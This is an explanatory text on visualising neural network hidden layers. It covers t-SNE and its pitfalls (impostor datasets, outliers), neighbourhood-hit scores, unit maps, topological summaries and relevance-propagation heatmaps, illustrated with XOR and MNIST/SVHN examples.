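The XOR network's hidden layer has only two units, so we can plot its representations directly, as in RoboSathi's *XOR Problem*. The two inputs with answer 1 both map to (1, 0), and a straight line separates this point from the other two, at (0, 0) and (2, 1). One such line is h1 − 2h2 = 0.5, where the output equals the cut-off.

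The hidden layer brings one class together but moves the two inputs with answer 0 further apart, from a distance of about 1.4 to 2.2. A layer can therefore make classes easy to separate without gathering each one into a cluster.

The activity of a layer with more than two or three units must be projected into fewer dimensions before it can be mapped. Rauber and colleagues drew such maps in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their main fully connected network has four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and ten outputs. They trained one copy on MNIST and another on the house numbers of SVHN, and the two copies reached test accuracies of 98.52% and 77.38%, respectively. For each map, they recorded one layer's activations for 2,000 random test images and used t-SNE to reduce the 1,000 dimensions to two.

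### How t-SNE places the points

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method, whose name is short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. It turns the distances between representations into probabilities, does the same for the distances on the map, and moves the map points until the two sets of probabilities are similar.

Let u(i) be the representation of input i and m(i) its position on the map. The input affinities are

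p(j|i) = exp(−‖u(i) − u(j)‖² / 2σ(i)²) / Σk≠i exp(−‖u(i) − u(k)‖² / 2σ(i)²)

One can read p(j|i) as the probability of choosing input j as a neighbour of input i, if that probability falls with distance along a bell curve of width σ(i). The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count and is usually between 5 and 50. The algorithm then finds the σ(i) that gives each input this perplexity, so the curve is narrow where points are dense and wide where they are sparse. Perplexity is defined as 2^H, where H = −Σj p(j|i) log2 p(j|i).

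In the XOR hidden layer, with 2σ² = 1, the input (1, 0) has an affinity of 0.67 to (0, 1), 0.24 to (0, 0) and 0.09 to (1, 1). The perplexity is 2.3, so the third neighbour, (1, 1), has little influence.

Next, the algorithm combines the two directions into one number per pair, where n is the number of inputs:

p(i,j) = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

This gives every input some influence on the map, even an outlier that no other input would pick. The output affinities use a different curve:

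q(i,j) = (1 + ‖m(i) − m(j)‖²)^(−1) / Σk≠l (1 + ‖m(k) − m(l)‖²)^(−1)

This curve, a Student t-distribution, falls much more slowly than a bell curve. The bell curve e^(−d²) drops to 1% of its peak at a distance of 2.1, while 1/(1 + d²) drops to 1% at about 10. The slower fall is needed because a plane has too little room. Only three points on a plane can all be equally far from each other, compared with 11 in ten dimensions. If the map kept all the small distances accurate, the many points at moderate distances would crowd together in the middle for lack of space. The slower curve lets moderately different inputs sit far apart on the map, which leaves gaps between clusters.

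The objective is to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

C = Σi Σj p(i,j) log [p(i,j) / q(i,j)]

t-SNE penalises drawing close neighbours far apart more than drawing distant points close together. A pair of close neighbours drawn far apart, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the sum. A distant pair drawn close together, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, adds −0.02, and is penalised only because the q values have to add up to 1, which leaves less for other pairs. As a result, t-SNE mostly keeps true neighbours together and is less reliable about larger distances.

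The map points start at random positions close to the centre, and gradient descent moves them. The gradient for one point is

∂C/∂m(i) = 4 Σj [p(i,j) − q(i,j)] [m(i) − m(j)] (1 + ‖m(i) − m(j)‖²)^(−1)

Since descent goes against the gradient, two points attract each other when p is larger than q and repel each other when p is smaller. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps and multiplied every p by 4 for the first 50. This pulls neighbours into tight clusters early, while the clusters still have empty space to move through.

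t-SNE does not use class labels, which only determine the colours of the points in the finished map. The original algorithm compares every pair of points, so its running time grows with the square of their number. Rauber and colleagues used a faster approximation, from van der Maaten's *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (2014), whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of points.

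### Neighbourhood hit

Rauber and colleagues used the neighbourhood hit to measure how well a map separates the classes. A point's neighbourhood hit is the share of its six nearest points on the map that belong to the same class as it does, and a map's score is the average over all its points. If points were placed without regard to class and all ten classes were equally common, the score would be about 10%.

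With one neighbour instead of six, the XOR inputs score 0%, because the nearest neighbours of each input have the other answer. The hidden layer scores 50%. The two inputs with answer 1 share a point there, so they are each other's nearest neighbours, but the other two, at (0, 0) and (2, 1), are both closest to that shared point. The network still makes no errors. Rauber and colleagues warn more generally that unclear separation on a map doesn't necessarily mean the classification task is difficult.

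Scores from different papers are often not comparable, for example because they are based on different neighbourhood sizes. *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques* (2020) uses 20 sizes, from 0.25% to 5% of all points, whereas six neighbours out of 2,000 points is 0.3%.

The score also uses only the map and the labels, so it doesn't measure how faithfully the map represents the layer's activity. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, trained a network to produce meaningless maps that score well. Starting from an Isomap projection of MNIST, they raised the neighbourhood hit from 0.42 to 0.61 while the points collapsed into shapes with no relation to the data. The same procedure lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.62 when it started from a t-SNE map, so how easily the score can be inflated depends on the starting map.

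### What an untrained network already separates

Rauber and colleagues reported these scores:

| Data | What the map shows | Neighbourhood hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer, untrained | 83.78% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer, trained | 98.36% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, untrained | 20.94% |
| SVHN | First hidden layer, trained | 52.78% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer, trained | 67% |

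The researchers had expected the untrained MNIST network to separate the digits much less well than the pixels do. But its last hidden layer produced a map with mostly clear clusters, even though its weights were random. Most of the structure in the trained map was there before training, though a viewer who saw only that map might credit training with all of it. Training reduced the share of neighbours from the wrong class from about 16% to under 2%.

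Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad (2020), in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, retrained the same kind of network, saw the same early separation, and attributed it to the data. Two images of a 0 share many bright pixels, so a random weighted sum of the pixels gives similar results for both, and a layer of 1,000 such sums largely preserves the similarity. Van der Maaten and Hinton misclassified only 5.13% of MNIST digits using the pixels alone, by giving each digit the label of its nearest neighbour on a t-SNE map.

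Comparing a map with one made before training can change how it is interpreted. Ye (2025), in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens*, trained an MLP without biases on MNIST. For each image, Ye removed the inactive units, multiplied the remaining weights into a single matrix, and mapped the matrices for 1,000 test images with t-SNE. Before training, 0 and 6 were already somewhat separate, 4, 7 and 9 were mixed together, and the 1s formed several separate groups. After training, most digits had their own region, but the 1s were still divided. Ye suggests that the network learned to keep specialised strategies for different ways of writing a 1. Since the 1s were already divided before training, the division may come from the images instead.

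The baseline before training is lower on harder data. In *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a small convolutional network sorts photographs of cats and cars. On a t-SNE map, the nearest neighbour has the same label for about 62% of the images before training and 78% after, and chance would give about 50%. The book describes the untrained map as having no visible structure, but it seems to have a little, since 62% is above chance.

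A single untrained network may not be enough for the comparison. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) represents the activity of very small fully connected networks as geometric complexes, built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. For one architecture, five of the twelve complexes from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same inputs. The sizes of the untrained networks' complexes varied strongly with the random starting weights.

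Untrained networks can also match trained ones, but only in some respects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how far the features of different vision models agree. The correlation between this agreement and how well a model predicted activity in a visual area of the brain was 0.74 among trained models but 0.06 among untrained ones. Agreement still predicted untrained models' accuracy on an odd-one-out task (0.67).

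Maps of this kind remain common. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) maps a hidden layer of 24 units in a network that distinguishes 4s from 9s, and finds two clear clusters both before and after removing 95% of the weights. This is good evidence that the smaller network still separates the digits. One would need a third map, made before training, to find out how much of the separation came from training.

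The trained MNIST map is also useful for finding errors. Points surrounded by those of another class were often images that the network misclassified. In one example, a badly written 3 sits beside the cluster of 5s, and the network misclassifies it as a 5.

### Why each house number formed two clusters

Training had a much larger effect on the house numbers. The untrained SVHN map hardly separates the digits, while in the trained network the separation improves from the first hidden layer to the last. Rauber and colleagues saw the same improvement with depth in most of the networks they trained.

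The neighbourhood hit is only a rough guide to accuracy. The last layer of the SVHN network scored 67%, while the network was right 77% of the time. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, was slightly more accurate, at 79%, but its last hidden layer scored only 53%.

In the trained SVHN map, each digit seemed to form two clusters instead of one. The pattern was clearer in the last hidden layer (512 fully connected units) of a convolutional network trained on the same data. Rauber and colleagues selected points, looked at the corresponding images, and found that each pair of clusters separated dark digits on a light background from light digits on a dark background.

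This difference doesn't affect which digit an image shows, so they removed it. They blurred each image slightly, converted it to grey, and applied the Sobel operator, which measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. A row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 changes by 0, 1, 0 from pixel to pixel, and its negative, 1, 1, 0, 0, changes by 0, −1, 0. The size of the change is the same in both, so a dark digit and a light one end up as the same bright outline.

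They then trained the same architectures on the new images. The MLP's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points, which meant 1,030 more test images classified correctly, and the convolutional network's rose by 0.65 points. The double clusters disappeared from the maps, and the neighbourhood hit rose by 9.06 points for the MLP and 1.43 for the convolutional network. The convolutional network's smaller gain is unsurprising, because a convolutional layer can learn to detect edges by itself and the network had less room to improve.

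This is one of the better results for any picture of a hidden layer, because the picture led to a prediction that held. It doesn't prove that the split had limited the network's performance. The Sobel operator also removes colour and gradual changes in lighting, and either change could account for part of the gain. Researchers already knew that normalising the contrast of SVHN images sometimes helps, although according to Rauber and colleagues nobody had used the two kinds of digit to justify it.

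It is also unclear whether the network learned the split. The project page for *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* describes it as something useless that the network learned. But a digit and its negative have very different pixel values, so the split may already have been in the data, like the early clusters in MNIST. A network that had learned more might have removed the split.

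### Trails across layers and training

A series of maps can show how representations change, but separate runs of t-SNE may arbitrarily put the same cluster in different places. To follow the MNIST images through the four layers of the MLP, Rauber and colleagues made an ordinary map of the first layer and used its positions as the starting point for the map of every layer. They connected each image's four positions with a line and bundled neighbouring lines to reduce clutter. Colour marks the digit, and the lines get brighter towards the later layers.

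The clusters stayed in place throughout, and some became tighter. Few lines ran from one cluster to another. Most of the separation was already present in the first layer, and later layers mainly refined it.

One map shows how the last hidden layer of the convolutional network changes during training. It plots the same 2,000 images at six stages between epoch 0 and epoch 100, for a total of 12,000 points. Distances between stages are meaningful because each unit is the same unit at every stage. Distances between layers would not be, because the fifth unit of one layer does not correspond to the fifth unit of the next. The images' trails fan out from a dark, mixed centre to bright, separate clusters, even though t-SNE received no information about which epoch each point came from. The project page recommends more training examples of the digit 4, whose trails looked less well separated, but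 this suggestion is based only on the picture.

Cantareira and colleagues found the trails cluttered and the alignment between maps unreliable. They replaced t-SNE with a method that minimises

λ E(stress) + (1 − λ) E(alignment)

where the first term penalises distances that differ from those in the layer, and the second penalises maps that disagree with each other. They set λ to 0.5. Instead of drawing every trail, they fitted a field of arrows that shows the general direction of movement in each part of the map.

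For the MNIST network, the arrows between layers were faint, which suggested that the later layers did little. Cantareira and colleagues tested this by training a network with only the first hidden layer. After 100 epochs it reached 98.49% accuracy, compared with 98.41% for the network with all four hidden layers, so the other three were unnecessary for this task.

Arrows can also be faint because points move in opposite directions and cancel each other out. This happened when the same MLP was trained on CIFAR-10, where it reached only 28% accuracy after 100 epochs. Arrows alone therefore can't distinguish a layer that changes nothing from one that makes large but disorderly changes. Aligning the maps can also make them look more similar than the layers are.

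### Maps of the units themselves

The same table of activations can also produce a map with one point per unit. Rauber and colleagues define the dissimilarity of units i and j as

d(i,j) = 1 − |r(i,j)|

where r(i,j) is the correlation between the two units' activations over the input images. Units that always rise and fall together have a dissimilarity of 0, and so do units that always move in opposite directions. To place the points, they used multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all the distances and not only those between neighbours.

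Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive number leaves its correlations unchanged, so this map avoids the scaling problem of ReLU networks. It can't include dead units, because correlation is undefined for an activation that never varies.

The XOR network, with the unused unit h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2) added, gives these values over the four inputs:

| Pair | Correlation r | Dissimilarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
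| h1 and h2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| h2 and h3 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| h1 and h3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two units lie close together although one raises the output and the other lowers it. No flat map can show the distances between all three units exactly, because the path from h1 to h3 through h2 has length 0.85, while the direct distance is 1. On a plane, a detour is never shorter than the direct path.

All the published unit maps come from the convolutional network's last hidden layer. This layer is fully connected, but its inputs have passed through convolutional layers, so the maps don't show that a plain MLP would organise its units the same way.

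For MNIST, Rauber and colleagues coloured each unit by how well its activation distinguishes 8s from other digits, using a score from an ensemble of randomised decision trees. The units that did this best were scattered over the map before training and close together afterwards. The same happened for every other digit. For SVHN, they coloured each unit by the digit it distinguishes best, which divided the map almost completely into groups. Colour strength shows how a unit compares with the other units for that digit, so a bright unit may still be a poor detector.

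Combining the two kinds of map gives a more specific description of a unit. Unit 460 belongs to the group for the digit 3, but "a detector for 3" would not describe it accurately. When Rauber and colleagues coloured the map of images by this unit's activation, only one of the two clusters of 3s showed high activation, the one with light backgrounds. The unit also responded strongly to a 5 on a light background that looks rather like a 3.

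### Topographic activation maps

Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, made a more picture-like version of the unit map, modelled on the coloured head maps that neuroscientists use for brain activity. Their main test network is an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, trained on MNIST. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate each unit's average activation for every digit, and subtract its average over all digits.
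2. Arrange the units on a plane so that those with similar values are close together.
3. Spread the units out evenly, using simulated forces that close gaps and push apart units that are too close.
4. For each digit, colour the units red where they are more active than average and blue where they are less active, and blend the colours between them.

The arrangement is the same for all ten digits, so a viewer can compare the pictures directly. Krug and colleagues tried eleven ways of arranging the units, and the best started from UMAP, a projection method designed, like t-SNE, to preserve neighbourhoods. The third step matters because the colours fill any empty space. In a plain t-SNE arrangement, a few active units at the edge of a gap produced a large red area, which made it look as if most of the layer were active.

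Maps of hidden activity can help find wrong labels. Krug and colleagues relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in the Fashion-MNIST test data as trousers. The map for misclassified "trousers" then looked very similar to the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which pointed to the error. When they relabelled most 0s as 1s in a network's training data, the maps for correctly and wrongly classified 0s looked alike. This second pattern is weaker evidence of wrong labels, because it also appeared for trainers and ankle boots, which the network simply had trouble telling apart.

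During one pass through the MNIST training data, with the arrangement fixed to that of the final network, shapes began to emerge after about 20 of the 1,875 batches of images, and little changed after about 500. The pictures for 1 and 4 settled earlier than those for 0 and 6.

The averages in the first step can hide differences within a class. A single picture for each house number would merge the dark and light digits that t-SNE separated. Averages can also make an essential unit look unused. Krug and colleagues interpret an area that stays white for every class as spare capacity or as units that never switch on. But in the XOR network, h1 is equally active on average for both answers, so it would be white in both pictures even though every "yes" depends on it.

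## What a two-dimensional map can hide: identical pictures of different data

A t-SNE map can show tight, well-separated clusters even when the layer itself doesn't keep its classes far apart. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that, for any data set with clusters, it is possible to construct an "impostor" whose clusters barely exist but which produces exactly the same t-SNE maps.

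They measured the strength of clusters mainly with the silhouette score. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

s(i) = [b(i) − a(i)] / max{a(i), b(i)}

and the score of a data set is the average over all its points. A value near 1 means that clusters are small compared with the gaps between them, and a value near 0 means that there is hardly any gap. Negative values mean that clusters overlap.

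If we group the four XOR inputs by their answers, the inputs score −0.29 and the hidden layer scores 0.27. A straight line separates the two classes perfectly in the hidden layer, but its score is still low because the score measures compactness and the two inputs with answer 0 stay far apart there.

### Two data sets with one map

Take two clusters in which any two points of the same cluster are at distance 1 and any two points of different clusters are at distance 3. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Now add 100 to every squared distance:

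| | Original | Impostor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

In the impostor, points of the other cluster are only 4% further away than points of the same cluster. But t-SNE uses distances only to calculate affinities, and these stay the same. Suppose a point has one neighbour at squared distance 1 and another at 9, and 2σ² = 4. The two terms of the affinity formula are e^(−0.25) and e^(−2.25), which give the neighbours shares of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 100 multiplies both terms by e^(−25), and the shares don't change. In general, for any constant C,

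exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor is the same for all of a point's neighbours, so it cancels when the formula divides each term by the sum of all the terms. The perplexity depends only on the resulting shares, so the same σ still gives the perplexity the user asked for. Two runs from the same random start therefore produce the same map.

Multiplying all the distances by a constant has no effect either, because σ scales with them. To build an impostor, Bergam and colleagues shrink all the squared distances, add 1 to each, and calculate a set of points with the resulting distances. The amount of shrinking determines the impostor's silhouette score, which can be any positive fraction of the original's. The theorem holds for every perplexity and for every arrangement at which t-SNE could stop. A map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data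 with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

A demonstration on real data used measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. The t-SNE maps of the cells and of the impostor dataset were practically indistinguishable, but a picture of all the pairwise distances showed much weaker clusters in the impostor.

A hidden layer may have too few units for an exact impostor, which needs n − 1 dimensions for n points. The 2,000 images that Rauber and colleagues mapped would need 1,999, but their layers have only 1,000 units. Approximate impostors are easier to produce, because independent noise in many units adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which is nearly what the construction does. When Bergam and colleagues drew two clusters from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimensions increased, but the map hardly changed.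 They point out that this insensitivity can be an advantage, since it may filter out noise that would obscure real clusters.

### Nearly identical data with different maps

Almost identical data sets can also produce completely different maps. Adding C = 10,000 turns the squared distances 1 and 9 into 10,001 and 10,009, which differ by less than 0.1%. A large enough C brings the points of any data set as close to equally far apart as one likes, without changing its maps. Two data sets with completely different maps can therefore be made almost identical to each other while keeping those maps. Bergam and colleagues used this to prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce with the same number of points can come from two data sets whose squared distances are as similar as one likes. Their illustration uses 200 points whose squared distances differ by at most about 1%, and the maps look nothing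 alike.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves that if all the data points are exactly the same distance apart, the map that minimises the t-SNE objective has them all in one place. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly equidistant, and the paper proves that the best map crowds almost all of them into a tiny disc. The proof for the sphere uses one fixed σ for all points, whereas in practice the perplexity sets a separate σ for each.

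### One added point, and outliers

Adding a single point can also make clusters disappear from a map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the others, t-SNE no longer showed the clusters. The map from principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the points onto the plane along which they vary most, barely changed.

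In so many dimensions, the 400 points are all nearly equally far from one another, but each is only about 0.7 times as far from their mean as from another point. The point added at the mean therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and takes much of the affinity that previously went to members of the same cluster. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. It is more a means of attack than an everyday risk, because a point drawn from either cluster would almost never land at the mean.

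Outliers have the opposite problem, because t-SNE draws them too close to everything else. The affinities from a point to all the others add up to 1 even if the point is extremely far away, so they always pull it towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues divided the gap between an outlier and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). On a t-SNE map with many points, this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, whatever the data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2.

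One experiment used 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. The t-SNE map mixed the frauds with the ordinary transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. Similarly, a map of the hidden layer could hide an input at the edge of a cluster even if the network represents it very differently from all other inputs.

### What a clustered map does tell

The impostors don't contradict earlier theorems that support t-SNE. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) studied the early steps, when the algorithm scales up every input affinity. They proved that a cluster shrinks to a small ball on the map if the affinities within it are high enough. They noted that two clusters could still land in the same place, but considered this extremely unlikely.

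Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed that gap for data that meet two conditions. Each cluster needs a typical squared distance b, and γ sets how strict the conditions are:

- **Spherical:** any two points of a cluster have a squared distance of at least b/(1 + γ), and every point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
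- **Well separated:** any two points from different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' values of b.

If no cluster is too small, every cluster is visible on the map with high probability. A cluster is visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside the cluster. This can hold even when clusters overlap considerably. Gaussian clusters in d dimensions each have a radius of about d^(1/2), but their centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors.

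These theorems show that clustered data produce a clustered map. A person looking at a map has to infer in the other direction, from the map to the data, and the impostors show that this inference can fail. Li and Mossel also note that the positive results describe the map straight after the early steps, and with a much stronger multiplier than people use. Their small experiments suggest that both kinds of theorem can be right about the same map. t-SNE puts all the points very close together, and the clusters separate when one zooms in, but the neighbours within each cluster are mostly wrong.

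Real data also rarely meet the conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, tested seven data sets, including handwritten digits, and all of them violated the separation condition for every γ they tried. A trained hidden layer may come closer to meeting it than raw pixels do, but one would have to check. Yang and colleagues also presented five large data sets whose affinities had clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. For the three smallest, varying the perplexity from 10 to 150 did not help. A different method showed the clusters clearly, even though its maps scored worse on t-SNE's objective. The absence of clusters on a t-SNE map is therefore also weak evidence that the data have none.

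The best defence of the maps is that an impostor dataset keeps the order of neighbours, because adding a constant to all the squared distances does not change which of two points is closer to a third. If the nearest neighbour of a badly written 3 is a 5 in the original data, it is also a 5 in the impostor, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would make the same errors on both. A map can therefore be good evidence that a layer's neighbours mostly share a class without being reliable evidence of how wide the gap between the classes is.

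### Neighbours on any flat map

No method can always preserve even the neighbours of every point in a two-dimensional map. On a plane, a point can have at most five neighbours within a distance r that are all more than r from one another, because the lines from the point to any two of them must form an angle greater than 60 degrees. In the activation space of a layer with 1,000 units, a point can have hundreds of such neighbours.

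Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) generalised this kind of argument in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They represent the data as a graph that links each point to its neighbours, and call a map faithful if linked points are closer than some distance r and unlinked points are at least αr apart. With α = 1, the map shows exactly which points are neighbours. For nearly all graphs of n points, such a map in Euclidean space needs at least about n/15 dimensions, which is 133 for 2,000 points. If α is smaller, or if the map may use unusual kinds of distance, the required number of dimensions still grows, but only with the logarithm of n. The problem generally remains even when the data has clear clusters.

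"Nearly all graphs" is a weaker claim than it seems, because a typical graph links about half of all pairs at random, which no neighbour graph of real data does. For graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, the proven minimum is much lower. The definition of a faithful map is also strict, because a single misplaced pair violates it. The result shows that errors are unavoidable for most graphs, but not how many errors a typical map of a hidden layer contains.

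### Checks before trusting a map

The most direct check is to calculate distances in the layer itself. The silhouette score of the full representations, or a picture of all pairwise distances sorted by class, distinguishes an impostor from the original. In a ReLU network, however, these distances depend on how the units are scaled. Multiplying the second hidden unit of the XOR network by 10 raises the silhouette score of the input (1, 1) from −0.37 to −0.01, so small differences in the score mean little.

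Comparing the map with a PCA projection helps with added points and outliers but is less useful against impostors, because adding a constant to the squared distances stretches the axes of a PCA plot without changing the order or relative spacing of the points along each axis. With two clusters of 100 points and the distances in the earlier table, the first axis separates the clusters perfectly in both the original and the impostor. The share of the total variation along that axis falls from 80% in the original to about 4% in the impostor, so the percentage is worth checking as well as the plot. PCA can also merge clusters that t-SNE separates, as Arora and colleagues illustrate with ten Gaussian clusters.

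Repeating t-SNE with other random starts and perplexities guards against accidents of a single run. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) constructs infinitely many arrangements at which the gradient is zero, for data spread evenly around a centre. Some of these show clusters that the data don't have. The full result depends on two unproven conjectures, and it doesn't establish how often an ordinary run would stop at such an arrangement. But repetition can't expose an impostor dataset, because its maps match the original's at every setting. UMAP isn't an independent check either, since in Bergam and colleagues' experiments it also produced nearly the same clusters for the blood cells and their impostor.

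### Following connected pieces through the layers

Another option is to avoid the projection and summarise the layer's shape in its full number of dimensions. Paluzo-Hidalgo does this for MLPs with tools from topology, the study of properties such as how many separate pieces and loops a shape has. The method works as follows:

1. Record the representation of every input in every layer.
2. Cover the points of each layer with overlapping sets, for example a ball around each point.
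3. Draw a dot for each set, a line between two dots if their sets overlap, and a filled triangle if three sets share a common part.
4. Link each set to the set in the next layer that contains its image.

*Layer persistence* records when pieces merge and when loops appear or close as the balls grow within one layer. In the earlier example, single points join into two clusters at a distance of 1, and the clusters join at 3. In the impostor, the same events happen at 10.05 and 10.44, so the two-cluster stage ends almost immediately, a difference that t-SNE does not show.

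*MLP persistence* fixes the size of the balls in each layer and follows the pieces from layer to layer. The theory builds the sets backwards from the output so that each one maps into a single set of the next layer. The paths of two inputs can therefore merge but cannot split again. This backward construction is rarely possible in practice, so Paluzo-Hidalgo uses a simpler rule that joins two inputs in a layer if they are within a chosen distance of each other in that layer, are also joined in the next layer, and end up in the same group of outputs.

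With a distance of 1 in every layer, the XOR network has four pieces at the input, three in the hidden layer and two at the output. The hidden layer joins (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output layer joins (0, 0) and (1, 1). With a distance of 1.5 at the input, the count starts at three, so the summary shows only one of the two mergers, although the network is the same.

Paluzo-Hidalgo applied the method to 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions, each with 21 measurements. The task was to classify each recording as normal or concerning. In a network with hidden layers of 32, 16, 8 and 4 units, all the changes in pieces and loops happened within the first three layers, which suggested that the network was larger than necessary. A new network with a single hidden layer of 32 units reached an accuracy of 0.96. Its hidden layer gathered the data into three pieces, and each of the two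 main paths through the network contained data almost entirely from one class.

The smaller network is a useful result, similar to the one Cantareira and colleagues obtained from faint arrows on a map. But Paluzo-Hidalgo gives no accuracy for the larger network, so we don't know how removing three layers affected accuracy. The purity of the paths is also less informative than it looks, because the joining rule never connects inputs that end up in different output groups. Any accurate network should therefore produce nearly pure paths.

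The method itself has other limits. The user chooses the distance for each layer (here 1, 2.5 and 0.2) after looking at the layer persistence. A theorem guarantees that small changes to the cover of the output have only small effects on the layer persistence, but the XOR counts show how much a larger change in distance can matter. The calculations require so much computation that Paluzo-Hidalgo had to thin out the data, and the method still can't handle large networks.

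### Complexes of units

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (November 2026) uses similar shapes to show units instead of inputs. The dots are hidden units, and an arrow leads from a group of units to another unit if suppressing the group changes that unit's activation. To suppress a group, the method changes the input until the group switches off, and lets every other unit respond. Setting the group to zero directly could create a combination of activations that no input produces.

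The XOR network shows how this differs from ordinary ablation. At the input (1, 1), the shortest way to switch off h2 is to move to (0.5, 0.5), where h1 has dropped from 2 to 1. That drop counts as evidence for an arrow from h2 to h1, although h2 sends nothing to h1 and the two units only depend on the same inputs. An arrow means that two units change together when the input changes in a certain way, whether or not one feeds into the other.

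The test networks sort points on a plane into its four quadrants. In one of the hand-built networks, four first-layer units detect whether x and y are positive or negative. The arrows that needed the least suppression linked each quadrant's unit with the two correct detectors. Only 40% of this network's arrows ran along a direct connection. Trained networks gave complexes with up to 365 parts, compared with at most 23 for the hand-built ones, but the comparison with untrained networks showed that size is not a sign of learning.

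The method was meant to reveal units that take part in several features, and groups of units whose joint effect exceeds the effects of their members, but it doesn't yet do either reliably. The unit found in the greatest number of the largest parts was not one of those designed to mix features, and the test for a group doesn't compare the group's effect with its members' effects. The number of groups to test also grows so quickly with the number of units that the experiments stop at networks with eight hidden units.

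## Marking the inputs behind one decision: heatmaps for a digit classifier

A heatmap gives each input value a score for its part in one output. For an image, each score can be shown as a colour at its pixel's position, typically red for evidence in favour of a class and blue for evidence against it. When a network mistakes a badly written 3 for a 5, a heatmap can help show which parts of the image led to the mistake, whereas a map of a hidden layer can show only that the network places the 3 among the 5s.

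*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) tests such heatmaps on several fully connected MNIST classifiers. The smallest had two hidden layers of 400 tanh units and a test accuracy of 98.25%. The larger ones had three hidden layers of 1,296 units, either ReLU or tanh. Their training images included shifted digits and random specks, so that the networks had to rely on a digit's shape rather than its exact position. They reached 99.2% after a million training steps, and Bach and colleagues also examined a version stopped after 10,000 steps, at about 97%.

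### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the gradient of the output f with respect to each input, ∂f/∂x(i). Activation maximisation follows the same kind of gradient, but here one calculates it only once, at a real input. At the XOR input (1, 1), both hidden units are on, so the output follows the formula

y = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = −x1 − x2 + 2

and the gradient is (−1, −1).

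Gradient times input multiplies each input's value by its slope. This gives the input's term in the formula, which is −1 for both x1 and x2. The bias of h2 contributes the remaining +2, and the three terms add up to the output, 0.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of Bach and colleagues, starts with the output value and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. The value that reaches a unit is its relevance, R(j). In the basic rule, input i receives from unit j

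R(i←j) = R(j) × x(i) w(i,j) / z(j)

where z(j) is the unit's pre-activation. Each input thus receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the unit, and its total relevance is the sum over all the units it feeds. The guiding principle is conservation: the relevances in every layer should add up to the output. With this rule they do so only if one counts the biases, because the inputs to unit j together receive R(j) × (1 − b(j)/z(j)).

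At (1, 1) the rule divides 0 by 0, since the output and its pre-activation are both 0. Just beside that point the two values cancel in the division, and the relevances approach 2 for h1 and −2 for h2. h1 passes 1 to each input. h2 has a pre-activation of 1, made up of 1 from each input and −1 from the bias, so it passes −2 to each input and +2 to the bias. The totals are −1 for each input and +2 for the bias, the same as for gradient times input.

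The two methods always agree in a ReLU network with a linear output, as long as no division by zero occurs. An active ReLU unit's activation equals its pre-activation, so z(j) cancels at every step and only the input and the slope remain. With tanh units, the methods can differ. Bach and colleagues also offer a version that adds a small constant to the denominators to keep them from being very small. At (1, 1), that version makes every score 0 because there is no relevance to pass back.

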